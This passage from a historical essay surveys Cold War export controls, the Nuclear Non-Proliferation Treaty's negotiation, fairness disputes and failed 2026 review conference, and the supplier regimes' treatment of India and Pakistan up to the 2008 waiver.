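Japan and Norway resented some of the American pressure, but they tightened their laws. Europe had responded very differently in 1982. European governments had supported the pipeline contracts, whereas Toshiba Machine had deceived its own government to make a sale that Japanese law already prohibited.

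The sale's effect on the naval balance is harder to measure. The Pentagon estimated that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, and other estimates ran as high as $100 billion. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar equipment from France. King's College London considers the true cost difficult to determine.

### Espionage, front companies and copying

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, revealed the scale of the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. He photographed 4,000 KGB documents about it, and France told Reagan about him in the summer of 1981, according to Weiss (1996), in *Duping the Soviets*. Some accounts claim that the CIA responded by supplying sabotaged technology that blew up a Siberian pipeline, but Schneier (2020), in *Story of Gus Weiss*, doubts that the explosion happened.

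In 1985 the US Office of the Secretary of Defense published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which describes two acquisition programmes. In one, Soviet weapons designers requested particular documents or machines, and a central commission assigned the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents they acquired each year were unclassified, and many came from conferences and commercial databases.

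The other programme bought production equipment in bulk, often through private traders who diverted it. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part. One West German trader, Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 companies. In 1983 he bought seven large American VAX computers through dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany and tried to send them to the Soviet Union. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

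Soviet engineers also copied what they obtained. Their Ryad computers followed the design of the IBM 370. They modelled a microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and copied most of its part number. Copying saved time on debugging and let them run foreign software, according to 1985 notes in SAILDART, an archive of Stanford computer files. The notes suggest that stopping the smuggling of one VAX model might delay a Soviet copy by six months.

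The American assessment comes from an interested party, since its publishers wanted tighter controls. It also uses Soviet estimates of the money saved. It acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings, but describes these estimates as conservative.

### Controls or the planned economy?

The Pentagon estimated that the Soviet Union was 10 to 12 years behind the West in microelectronics in the mid-1970s, but only four to six years behind by 1985. It attributed much of this progress to more than 2,500 major pieces of Western manufacturing equipment, some of which the controls did not cover. On this evidence, the embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from narrowing the gap, though it may have slowed its progress.

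The planned economy was probably the deeper reason for the lag. The Office of the Secretary of Defense itself blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. Soviet scientists were strong in basic research, but industry struggled to mass-produce reliable products from advanced designs. The office predicted that even major reforms would not end the need for Western innovations. A 1986 US government paper in the Reagan Library describes Soviet arms factories as relying on semiskilled or unskilled workers, general-purpose tools and long production runs.

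Before 1980 the Soviet Union could lawfully buy electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips, and it bought hundreds of tons, so materials were not always the obstacle. European and Japanese officials and businessmen told the Office of Technology Assessment that ending CoCom would make only a small difference to trade. The communist states had too little to sell in return, and their bureaucracies were difficult to deal with. One computer executive said that the trouble of installing machines in the Soviet provinces would have deterred him even without an embargo.

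But controls added to these difficulties. Soviet collectors fully or partly met only about a third of their requests each year, which the Pentagon took as a sign that controls and security measures were having some effect. Smuggling also cost money and put shipments at risk of seizure. This evidence can't reliably show how many years the embargo held Soviet computing back, but it suggests why a leaky embargo could still be useful. A country that depended on copying needed a new Western model each time the technology advanced, so each delay mattered. Delays would have mattered less to a country that was better at developing its own substitutes.

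### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom ended because the Cold War ended. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, German unification removed East Germany from its targets, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The members dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994, although many kept its restrictions in national law while they negotiated a replacement.

In July 1996 the former CoCom members and other governments established the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia and several other former targets of CoCom's controls were founding members, and India joined in 2017. The members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and exchange information about sales. Each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, whereas any CoCom member could veto another's sale. The arrangement has more members than CoCom had, now 42, but much less power to deny anyone a technology.

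Encryption software was an early test of whether export controls could work on something people could copy. People could send it across a border over a telephone line, whereas a Toshiba milling machine weighed 220 tonnes and its Soviet buyers needed foreign specialists to install its control system.

The United States treated strong encryption as a munition. In the mid-1990s, American companies could sell full-strength products at home but generally had to limit export versions to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined group with ordinary computers to search. Each extra bit doubles the work, so searching every possible value of the 128-bit keys sold to Americans was hopeless.

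In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for three years but closed the case in 1996 without charges. Because the export rules exempted printed books, PGP's supporters also published its source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

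American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors while anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

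## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The communist states never agreed to CoCom's embargo, but almost every state that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars from having nuclear weapons has signed it. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in March 1970 and is still in force. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may keep nuclear weapons for an unspecified time. The other 186 have promised not to acquire any, and about four and a half billion people, more than half the world's population, live in them.

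### What each side promised

In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. In Article II, the other members agree not to receive or manufacture them. *Law as discursive resource* (Hamidi, 2019) notes that the treaty never defines "manufacture", so governments can argue over whether the word covers only a finished bomb or also its parts and fuel.

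Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It also bars all members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply there. Tannenwald points out in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the five nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, and only for a tiny fraction of their facilities.

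Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for bombs. *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, describes how Western specialists often regard the right as a flaw in the treaty, while many non-nuclear governments see it as one of the main benefits of joining.

Article VI contains the promise to disarm. It commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would include conventional forces. The article sets no deadline, and on a plain reading it requires governments only to negotiate, not to reach an agreement. The International Court of Justice read it more strictly in a 1996 advisory opinion, holding that states must also bring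 negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition, and no others can, even if they build nuclear weapons.

Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The same article gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which the members would decide how long to extend it.

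### How states without the bomb changed the draft

Ireland proposed negotiating a non-proliferation treaty in 1958, when only three states had the bomb. Many governments were reluctant. Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, recounts that Sweden was considering its own weapons and told its diplomats to stall, while the United States had plans for a nuclear force under joint NATO command. The superpowers fully backed the idea only after China's first nuclear test in 1964, which they feared other states would copy. Formal talks began the next year in a Geneva committee that the superpowers chaired jointly. France refused to attend, and China was not a member.

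The first American draft, in August 1965, contained no commitment to disarm. William Foster, the chief US negotiator, argued that neither disarmament nor non-proliferation should wait for the other. The non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc and held eight seats on the committee, wanted the two linked. That year they sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution with five principles for the treaty. One called for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and another for the treaty to be a step towards disarmament. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told senators in February 1966 that he was surprised that non-nuclear states were less interested in security guarantees than in disarmament.

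The superpowers made concessions because they realised that many non-aligned states would otherwise not sign. They accepted Article VI, although India failed to get a timetable into it. They also agreed to a conference after five years to review how members were carrying out the treaty, with the option of more at five-year intervals. This arrangement was new at the time. Together with the 25-year limit and the right to withdraw, these terms let non-nuclear governments, which Egeland describes as "equal in waiting", present their lower status as temporary.

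Article VI, the promise to disarm, did almost nothing for anyone's security, and officials of the nuclear powers privately admitted that they did not expect it to bring about disarmament. Mohamed Shaker, who negotiated for Egypt, described the promise as a quid pro quo for giving up nuclear weapons, and as more a question of principle than of security. The historian Roland Popp argues that people invented the idea of a "grand bargain" afterwards, and that the superpowers drove the process for their own Cold War reasons. Egeland accepts that the superpowers drove the process, but points out that the negotiators deliberately worded the text so that non-aligned governments could read it as a bargain. If those governments signed on that reading, they have a fair complaint when the nuclear powers do not take the promise seriously.

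The treaty also divided the non-nuclear states. Allies of the superpowers gave up the right to their own bombs but remained under a superpower's nuclear protection, and some had American weapons on their soil. Non-aligned states had no such protection. India's delegate, V.C. Trivedi, objected to sorting nations into three categories.

India, Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and Spain refused to sign. China and France did not join until 1992. Most of the others joined eventually, and by 2018 the only states outside the treaty were India, Israel, Pakistan, newly independent South Sudan and North Korea, which had withdrawn.

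### The price of making it permanent

When the treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, a conference in New York had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties could decide for all of them. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty. Non-nuclear members had more reason to hesitate, because each renewal would have given them a chance to demand progress on disarmament.

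More than a hundred states sponsored a Canadian proposal for permanent extension, enough to win a vote. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote because it would have put the minority's discontent on record. The members instead agreed on a package. They promised to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, to negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs, and to hold more thorough reviews. According to Tannenwald, the package's statement of principles specified for the first time that the goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons, not just to negotiate in good faith.

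Israel had not joined the treaty, and Arab governments suspected it of having a small nuclear arsenal. They refused to let the extension pass without a vote until the conference adopted a resolution that called on all states in the Middle East to join the treaty and called for a zone in the region free of weapons of mass destruction.

Governments have since kept few of these promises in full. Diplomats completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and China among nine states still blocking it by not ratifying. The ban on producing bomb material never got past the preliminary stage. In 2010 the members agreed to hold a conference on the Middle East zone by 2012, but it did not take place. Egypt's delegation walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in April 2013, and its ambassador, Hisham Badr, said his region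 felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

After the permanent extension, the non-nuclear states could no longer bargain over the treaty's renewal, which had been their best collective leverage. A dissatisfied government can still complain or leave by itself.

### Has the treaty stopped anyone?

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) judges this record impressive by historical standards, but a politician's warning is a weak baseline.

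Six states built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the treaty took effect: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states and, by most accounts, Israel. In the 56 years since, four more have built them. India, Pakistan and South Africa were not members when they built theirs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. South Africa later dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty.

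The number of attempts fell less clearly. Scholars' counts vary, but roughly thirty states have at least explored nuclear weapons since 1945. Many of them, like Sweden, did so before the treaty existed, but Pakistan, South Africa, Libya and South Korea all began or stepped up weapons work in the 1970s. Iraq, Libya and North Korea pursued weapons while they were members of the treaty. Few of the many states that tried to get weapons during the treaty years succeeded.

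These counts can't show that the treaty was responsible. A government that doesn't want the bomb gives up nothing by signing, so members would forgo it more often than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Hamidi quotes, calls such treaties "effects of nonproliferation, not causes of it".

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used governments' decisions on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept such commitments, and controlled for this when comparing members with non-members. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains its members, but it doesn't fully rule out Betts's argument, because a government's general attitude to treaties is only a rough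 guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation relies much less on consent. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), they argue that the superpowers colluded to impose non-proliferation on everyone else. Each wanted to keep the bomb from the other's friends but was reluctant to pressure its own. They agreed that both would apply this pressure, so each benefited from the other's efforts. Together they could also reward states that complied and isolate those that did not. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty can restrain states that think it unfair, as long as the major powers keep enforcing it together.

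In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for defence, into stopping their nuclear weapons work. But these cases also support the rival claim that alliances did more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington had promoted the joint NATO force partly because it might dissuade West Germany and Italy from building their own bombs. Many other treaty members lacked the money, the engineers or an enemy that would have made the effort worthwhile. Egeland quotes an ambassador from a non-aligned state who acknowledged that very few non-nuclear states joined the treaty because of immediate security concerns.

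Most of the treaty's 191 memberships are little evidence of its effect, because only a few dozen states had both the means to build a weapon and some reason to want one. In those cases the treaty probably worked alongside other pressures. Inspections made a weapons programme harder to hide, and a protector that wanted to stop an ally could cite the promise the ally had made.

The negotiations themselves may also have led some governments to decide against nuclear weapons. Some scholars argue that Sweden's active part in the talks strongly influenced its decision to give up its weapons programme, because campaigning for disarmament gave it another source of prestige. Nobody has separated these influences well enough to say how many arsenals the treaty alone prevented.

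### "Nuclear apartheid" and the case for unequal rules

The phrase "nuclear apartheid" dates from the Geneva talks. In 1967 Trivedi told the committee that countries with only civilian nuclear programmes could put up with "a nuclear weapons apartheid", but not with an "atomic apartheid" that held back their economies. His complaint was more about access to technology than about bombs. The wording was shrewd because non-aligned governments opposed both nuclear weapons and racial discrimination, though they disagreed about much else.

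Others later used the phrase more broadly. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh defended his country's 1998 nuclear tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". In 2010 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA applied the term to a plan for an international bank of nuclear fuel, which he saw as a threat to countries' right to make their own. Hamidi doubts that governments using the term want equality. She notes that India and Pakistan both sought recognition as nuclear-weapon states, which would have given them privileged status but kept the distinction between states with that status and those without it.

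But many governments with no interest in the bomb also think the treaty is unfair. Tannenwald identifies four grievances. Some states have nuclear weapons or an ally that protects them with its own, while the rest must rely on law and morality. The IAEA and the Security Council enforce non-proliferation, but no institution enforces disarmament. Inspections are compulsory only for the states without weapons. Finally, the nuclear powers and their supporters are narrowing the right to peaceful technology by asking more states to give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel.

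The last grievance has caused trouble even between the United States and its allies. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and supporters of non-proliferation began to call the deal the "gold standard". South Korea, which was negotiating its own agreement, thought it deeply unfair that the United States allowed Japan to enrich and reprocess but would not allow South Korea to do the same. A leading South Korean newspaper called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban".

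Tannenwald does not object to all unequal rules. States can accept them if there is a principled reason for the inequality, and the reason for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inequality was that it would be temporary. She argues that the treaty was meant to transform the world but now preserves the existing order in the interests of the nuclear powers.

They reply that they have already disarmed a great deal. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball notes that the two countries have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that none of the nuclear-armed states is negotiating any. China is building up its forces, and France has announced that it will expand its own.

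Conservative critics in the United States think the argument about fairness is irrelevant. They say governments make decisions about nuclear weapons for security reasons, so India, Iran and North Korea would have wanted them however fast the United States disarmed. One critic dismissed the complaint as "a cynical rationalization for the destabilizing pursuit of dangerous capabilities". That may well be true of some governments, but it doesn't explain why states that are not seeking weapons make the same complaint.

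A better defence of the treaty is that non-nuclear states gain most from their neighbours' restraint. If inspectors can confirm that Japan is not building a bomb, South Korea has less reason to build one. A non-aligned state has more to lose from the treaty's collapse than the United States, which could deter a new nuclear power with its own arsenal. Egeland counts this implicit bargain among non-nuclear powers as one of the conditions that made the treaty possible.

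Their neighbours' restraint under the treaty helps explain why dissatisfied governments remain members, but not all of them get this benefit. Israel never joined, so Egypt keeps its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons without receiving the same promise from the neighbour whose weapons concern it most. A state can also value its neighbours' restraint and still believe that the nuclear powers owe it something for its own restraint.

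The resentment shows mainly in many members' resistance to stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and international control of nuclear fuel. Tannenwald concludes that they object because they think these measures are unfair, not because they expect them to fail, although she allows that security and commercial interests also matter. Miller and colleagues describe a related suspicion that the United States uses the treaty to discipline countries it dislikes, which has won Iran some sympathy.

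American officials have argued that slow disarmament would merely disappoint people, while an Iranian bomb would threaten the treaty's existence. But Washington needs the disappointed members' help to pressure Iran, so it can't treat the two problems as entirely separate.

### The 2017 ban treaty

On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). It prohibits every member from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for the five. All the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the negotiations, and an American official called the idea "pie in the sky". The treaty took effect in January 2021. By December 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

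Opponents of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) have long worried that it would compete with the NPT and give governments an excuse to neglect the older treaty. So far there is little sign of this. No state has left the NPT in favour of the TPNW, which requires its members to keep at least the IAEA safeguards they already have. Participants at the TPNW's first review conference affirmed that it complements the NPT, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

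The two treaties conflict politically, though, because TPNW members want to stigmatise both the weapons that the NPT allows five states to keep and the nuclear protection that NATO members, Japan and South Korea rely on. Egeland sees the TPNW as a rejection of the nuclear hierarchy itself, which non-nuclear states had contested from inside the NPT for half a century.

The review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa presiding. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said global tensions make eliminating nuclear weapons more urgent and do not justify delay (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026). The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, while 46 other states attended as observers.

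The parties agreed on a declaration calling for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrines. They also promised to seek dialogue with the nuclear-armed states, according to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026). Their most practical decision was to set up a voluntary programme, managed by the UN, that will match people harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. They put off creating a trust fund for victims. The parties agreed fairly easily because they had no nuclear weapons to give up, and the treaty has not yet eliminated any warheads.

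### Three review conferences without a result

NPT members find it much harder to agree. Their review conferences work by consensus, so any member government can block a final document. The United States blocked one in 2015 over a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone. Russia blocked another in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine, over references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

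The conference of April and May 2026 broke down mainly over a sentence about Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

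Viet had already dropped paragraphs on North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected, and the cuts displeased Japan, South Korea and several European states. On the last day, the United States proposed saving the section on better reviews by making it a separate decision. According to Chatham House, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

On disarmament, however, the five nuclear powers worked together to force the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue". According to the United Nations account of the closing session, the text also lost other provisions, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. That principle was central for states that had accepted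 the 1995 package. Even a successful conference would therefore have given them less than earlier ones had.

When a review conference fails to agree on a final document, every member's legal obligations stay the same. Such failures are common, and only the conferences of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, out of eleven since 1975, agreed on a final document. But the last three conferences all failed, which had not happened before, and Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

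A review conference can succeed despite war and mistrust. The 1985 conference did, although nuclear arsenals were near their peak and Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier. Chatham House suggests it succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union put their quarrels aside to protect the treaty. If Coe and Vaynman are right that cooperation among the major powers holds the treaty together, losing that cooperation is more serious than failing to agree on a final document. In 2026 the five recognized nuclear-weapon states could agree on avoiding new duties for themselves, but not on how to treat Iran or North Korea.

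Still, North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal in 56 years, and the UN continues to count it among the treaty's 191 parties. A government risks little by complaining about the treaty, but if it left, it would be suspected of wanting a bomb and might face sanctions or an attack.

Egeland argues that such complaints have helped the inequality last. Since the 1970s, protests by non-nuclear states have led to new conferences, committees and promises, which restored the treaty's legitimacy for a time without ending the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He thought the TPNW might end this cycle, because its members no longer accept the distinction.

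Members can also protect themselves without leaving the treaty. In 2010, Argentina announced that it would reopen a uranium enrichment plant it had closed in the 1980s. President Cristina Kirchner said the country was recovering "a right that we should never have renounced", and that its nuclear energy would remain peaceful. The plant was lawful under Article IV, but enrichment shortens the time a state would need to build a bomb if it later decided to.

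## India and Pakistan outside the treaty

India and Pakistan never signed the NPT, so neither violated it by building nuclear weapons. The states that make nuclear equipment restricted sales to both anyway. When those states organised in 1975, India had about 620 million people and Pakistan almost 70 million. Together they now have about 1.7 billion, more than a fifth of the world's population.

Neither government agreed to the controls. India denounced them in public, built much of what it could not buy, and won an exemption in 2008. Pakistan relied far more on covert buying, through a network that later sold the technology to other countries, and it still has no exemption.

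### India's refusal and the 1974 test

India's diplomats called the draft treaty unfair, but India also faced a threat from China. As Jaswant Singh recounts in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), China attacked India in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, began to look into carrying out an underground nuclear explosion. His successor, Indira Gandhi, sought international guarantees of India's security but got none, and in 1968 her government decided not to sign the treaty.

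Sinha (2025), in *Nuclear Norms and International Law*, writes that India refused to join because the treaty discriminated between states and offered no clear path to disarmament. The discrimination also directly affected India's security, because the treaty's 1967 cut-off allowed China to join and keep its bomb, while India would have had to give up the option of building one.

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed, so no inspectors watched the reactor. India called the explosion peaceful. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, finds that the Canadian agreement may have allowed such a use but that, according to declassified American documents, the heavy-water agreement did not.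 Singh's claim that India broke no agreement in 1974 is therefore open to dispute.

### How the supplier groups work

Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in 1975 to stop this from happening again, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had not signed the NPT either, but it made nuclear equipment, so the others needed it in the group. Stewart and Sultan (2019), in *India, Pakistan and the NSG*, use American archives to show that the group was aimed at Pakistan almost as much as at India, because Pakistan had made clear that it would match an Indian bomb.

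The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, which decide by consensus. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export licences. One set covers the "trigger list" of reactors, nuclear fuel and other items made for nuclear use. The list gets its name because a sale triggers a demand for safeguards. The buyer's government must also promise to keep the goods out of nuclear explosives. The other set covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools that can make parts for cars or centrifuges.

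These rules go further than the treaty's own rule on exports. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) points out that the treaty covers neither reactor designs nor dual-use equipment. The Zangger Committee, a separate body of 39 governments, interprets the treaty's narrower rule, according to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026).

For its first 17 years, the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to sell India a reactor if inspectors could check that reactor, even if India's other plants went uninspected. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the members agreed in 1992 to sell trigger-list items only to states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. They made an exception for the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. India and Pakistan could not meet this condition without opening their weapons plants to inspectors.

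Even then, two members kept selling. Russia supplied fuel for an Indian power station, arguing that a shortage would make the station unsafe. China went on building reactors in Pakistan and claimed the contracts dated from before 1992.

In 1987 the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, which sets similar export controls for rockets. India had put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket in 1980, and a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. Members have a strong presumption against exporting any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, or its main parts, and they agree not to export factories for making them. They judge less sensitive items case by case. Like the nuclear group, the regime has no treaty or inspectors. It now has 35 members.

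### A rocket engine and a supercomputer

In January 1991 India's space agency, ISRO, ordered two cryogenic rocket engines from the Soviet organisation Glavkosmos, together with the technology to make more. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which are stored at extremely low temperatures, and get more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other engines do. ISRO wanted them to launch heavy communications satellites.

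The United States said the sale broke the missile guidelines. Neither India nor Russia belonged to the regime, but a 1990 American law allowed Washington to punish foreign organisations for such sales, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies. Russia gave way in July 1993 because it wanted a share of the commercial launch market and of the work on a space station, both of which the United States could offer. Russia withheld the technology but kept the right to sell finished engines, and India eventually received seven.

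The military case for the refusal was weak. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so a missile that uses it cannot be kept ready for launch. India had already tested its Agni ballistic missile in 1989 without cryogenic fuel. The refusal mainly held back a civilian satellite launcher.

ISRO began its own cryogenic engine project in 1994. The new launcher first flew in 2001 with a Russian engine. An Indian-made engine failed in April 2010, and another succeeded in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia withdrew the technology. The withdrawal did not cause all of that delay, since Indian engineers would have needed years to master production even with Russian help. They also followed the Russian design closely. India later developed a larger cryogenic engine of a different type, which helped send a lander to the Moon in 2023.

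The American refusal to sell India a supercomputer had a shorter effect. In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24 to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that it could also help design nuclear weapons and missiles. In 1987 they refused that model and approved a less powerful one, which India bought. Japan, the only other major maker of supercomputers, coordinated its export rules with those of the United States.

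The Indian government set up a centre for advanced computing in 1988 and gave it three years to build a supercomputer. In 1991 the centre unveiled the PARAM 8000, which linked many small processors instead of relying on a few very fast ones. Measured by top speed, the delay was about four years. But programmers had to rewrite their software to use so many processors at once, so the machine was not an equal substitute for a Cray. It also depended on British processors.

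Indian politicians and engineers often tell these stories as proof that denial made the country self-reliant. This is partly true, since the refusals gave both projects money and political support that they might not have had if India could have bought the goods. But ISRO had tried to buy the engine technology because it expected that to be quicker, and it was probably right. The centre that built the PARAM still depended on foreign chips decades later.

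Both projects also relied on engineers and institutions that India already had before the refusals. A country without them would have faced the delay without developing its own technology.

Uranium was harder for India to replace than reactor technology, because engineering cannot create more ore. India built its own power reactors after Canada ended its help, but by 2008 it was running many of them well below capacity for lack of fuel. It still relies heavily on imports, as Mukherji reports in *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?* (2026). India has long planned to ease the shortage with breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the UN that the breeder at Kalpakkam had achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation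 With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'* (2026). Construction began in 2004 and was due to finish in 2010.

### "Against Nuclear Apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own on 28 and 30 May. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended his country's tests that autumn in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*.

Singh argued that India had waited for disarmament and that the nuclear powers had ended any prospect of it. In his view, the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995 made their arsenals legitimate forever, and the test-ban treaty of 1996 then threatened to take away India's option of testing. The test-ban treaty could enter into force only if 44 named states, including India, ratified it. Singh called this coercion because it put pressure on a state that did not want to join.

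Meanwhile China was helping Pakistan with nuclear and missile technology, and the United States did little to stop it. Singh also observed that most of the states lecturing India were themselves protected by nuclear weapons, either their own or an ally's. This was true from "Vancouver to Vladivostok" and in Japan, South Korea and Australia. He thought it impossible to have one standard of security for them and another for India.

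This is a good argument against the treaty's inequality, but it could justify either the spread of nuclear weapons or their abolition. If nuclear deterrence is legitimate for every state that feels threatened, Pakistan had as good a case as India, and many other states would have one too. Singh accepted that Pakistan was now a nuclear-weapon state and still called for worldwide disarmament, yet he titled the section on India's new status "Join the Club".

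Indian critics rejected the argument at the time. An article in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was safer in 1998 than it had been ten years earlier, partly because relations with China had improved. It also said the tests went against India's long-held view of nuclear deterrence as "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders about security and to a widespread public wish for recognition. If so, the treaty's unfairness was part of the reason India tested, though fairer rules alone might not have prevented the tests.

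The American sanctions on India and Pakistan for their 1998 nuclear tests lasted a little over three years. American law required the president to end most aid, arms sales and government credit to both countries. Congress exempted food purchases in July 1998, when American farmers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, and that autumn it let the president waive many of the other measures. The Security Council told both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons but imposed no penalties. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries within two weeks, although neither had given up a weapon.

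### The 2008 waiver

Bush wanted India as a partner against a rising China. In July 2005 he and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would change its own law and try to change the international rules so that India could buy nuclear fuel and reactors.

*India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists several commitments that India offered in return. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and let IAEA inspectors into the civilian plants it declared. It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology, and it would bring its export controls into line with those of the suppliers. It also repeated its promise to hold no more nuclear tests. India did not have to give up any weapons or stop making material for new ones.

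The Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to agree on a waiver for India in August 2008. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted stricter conditions, including an end to trade if India tested again. The peace organisation WILPF accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that opposed the deal. On 6 September the group approved the waiver by consensus (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). The final text did not directly mention future Indian tests, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008). Each supplier could still keep its own policy and stop selling after a test.

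Manmohan Singh, in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". The Arms Control Association, in *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008), called the group's decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Both expected the decision to have larger effects than it has had so far.

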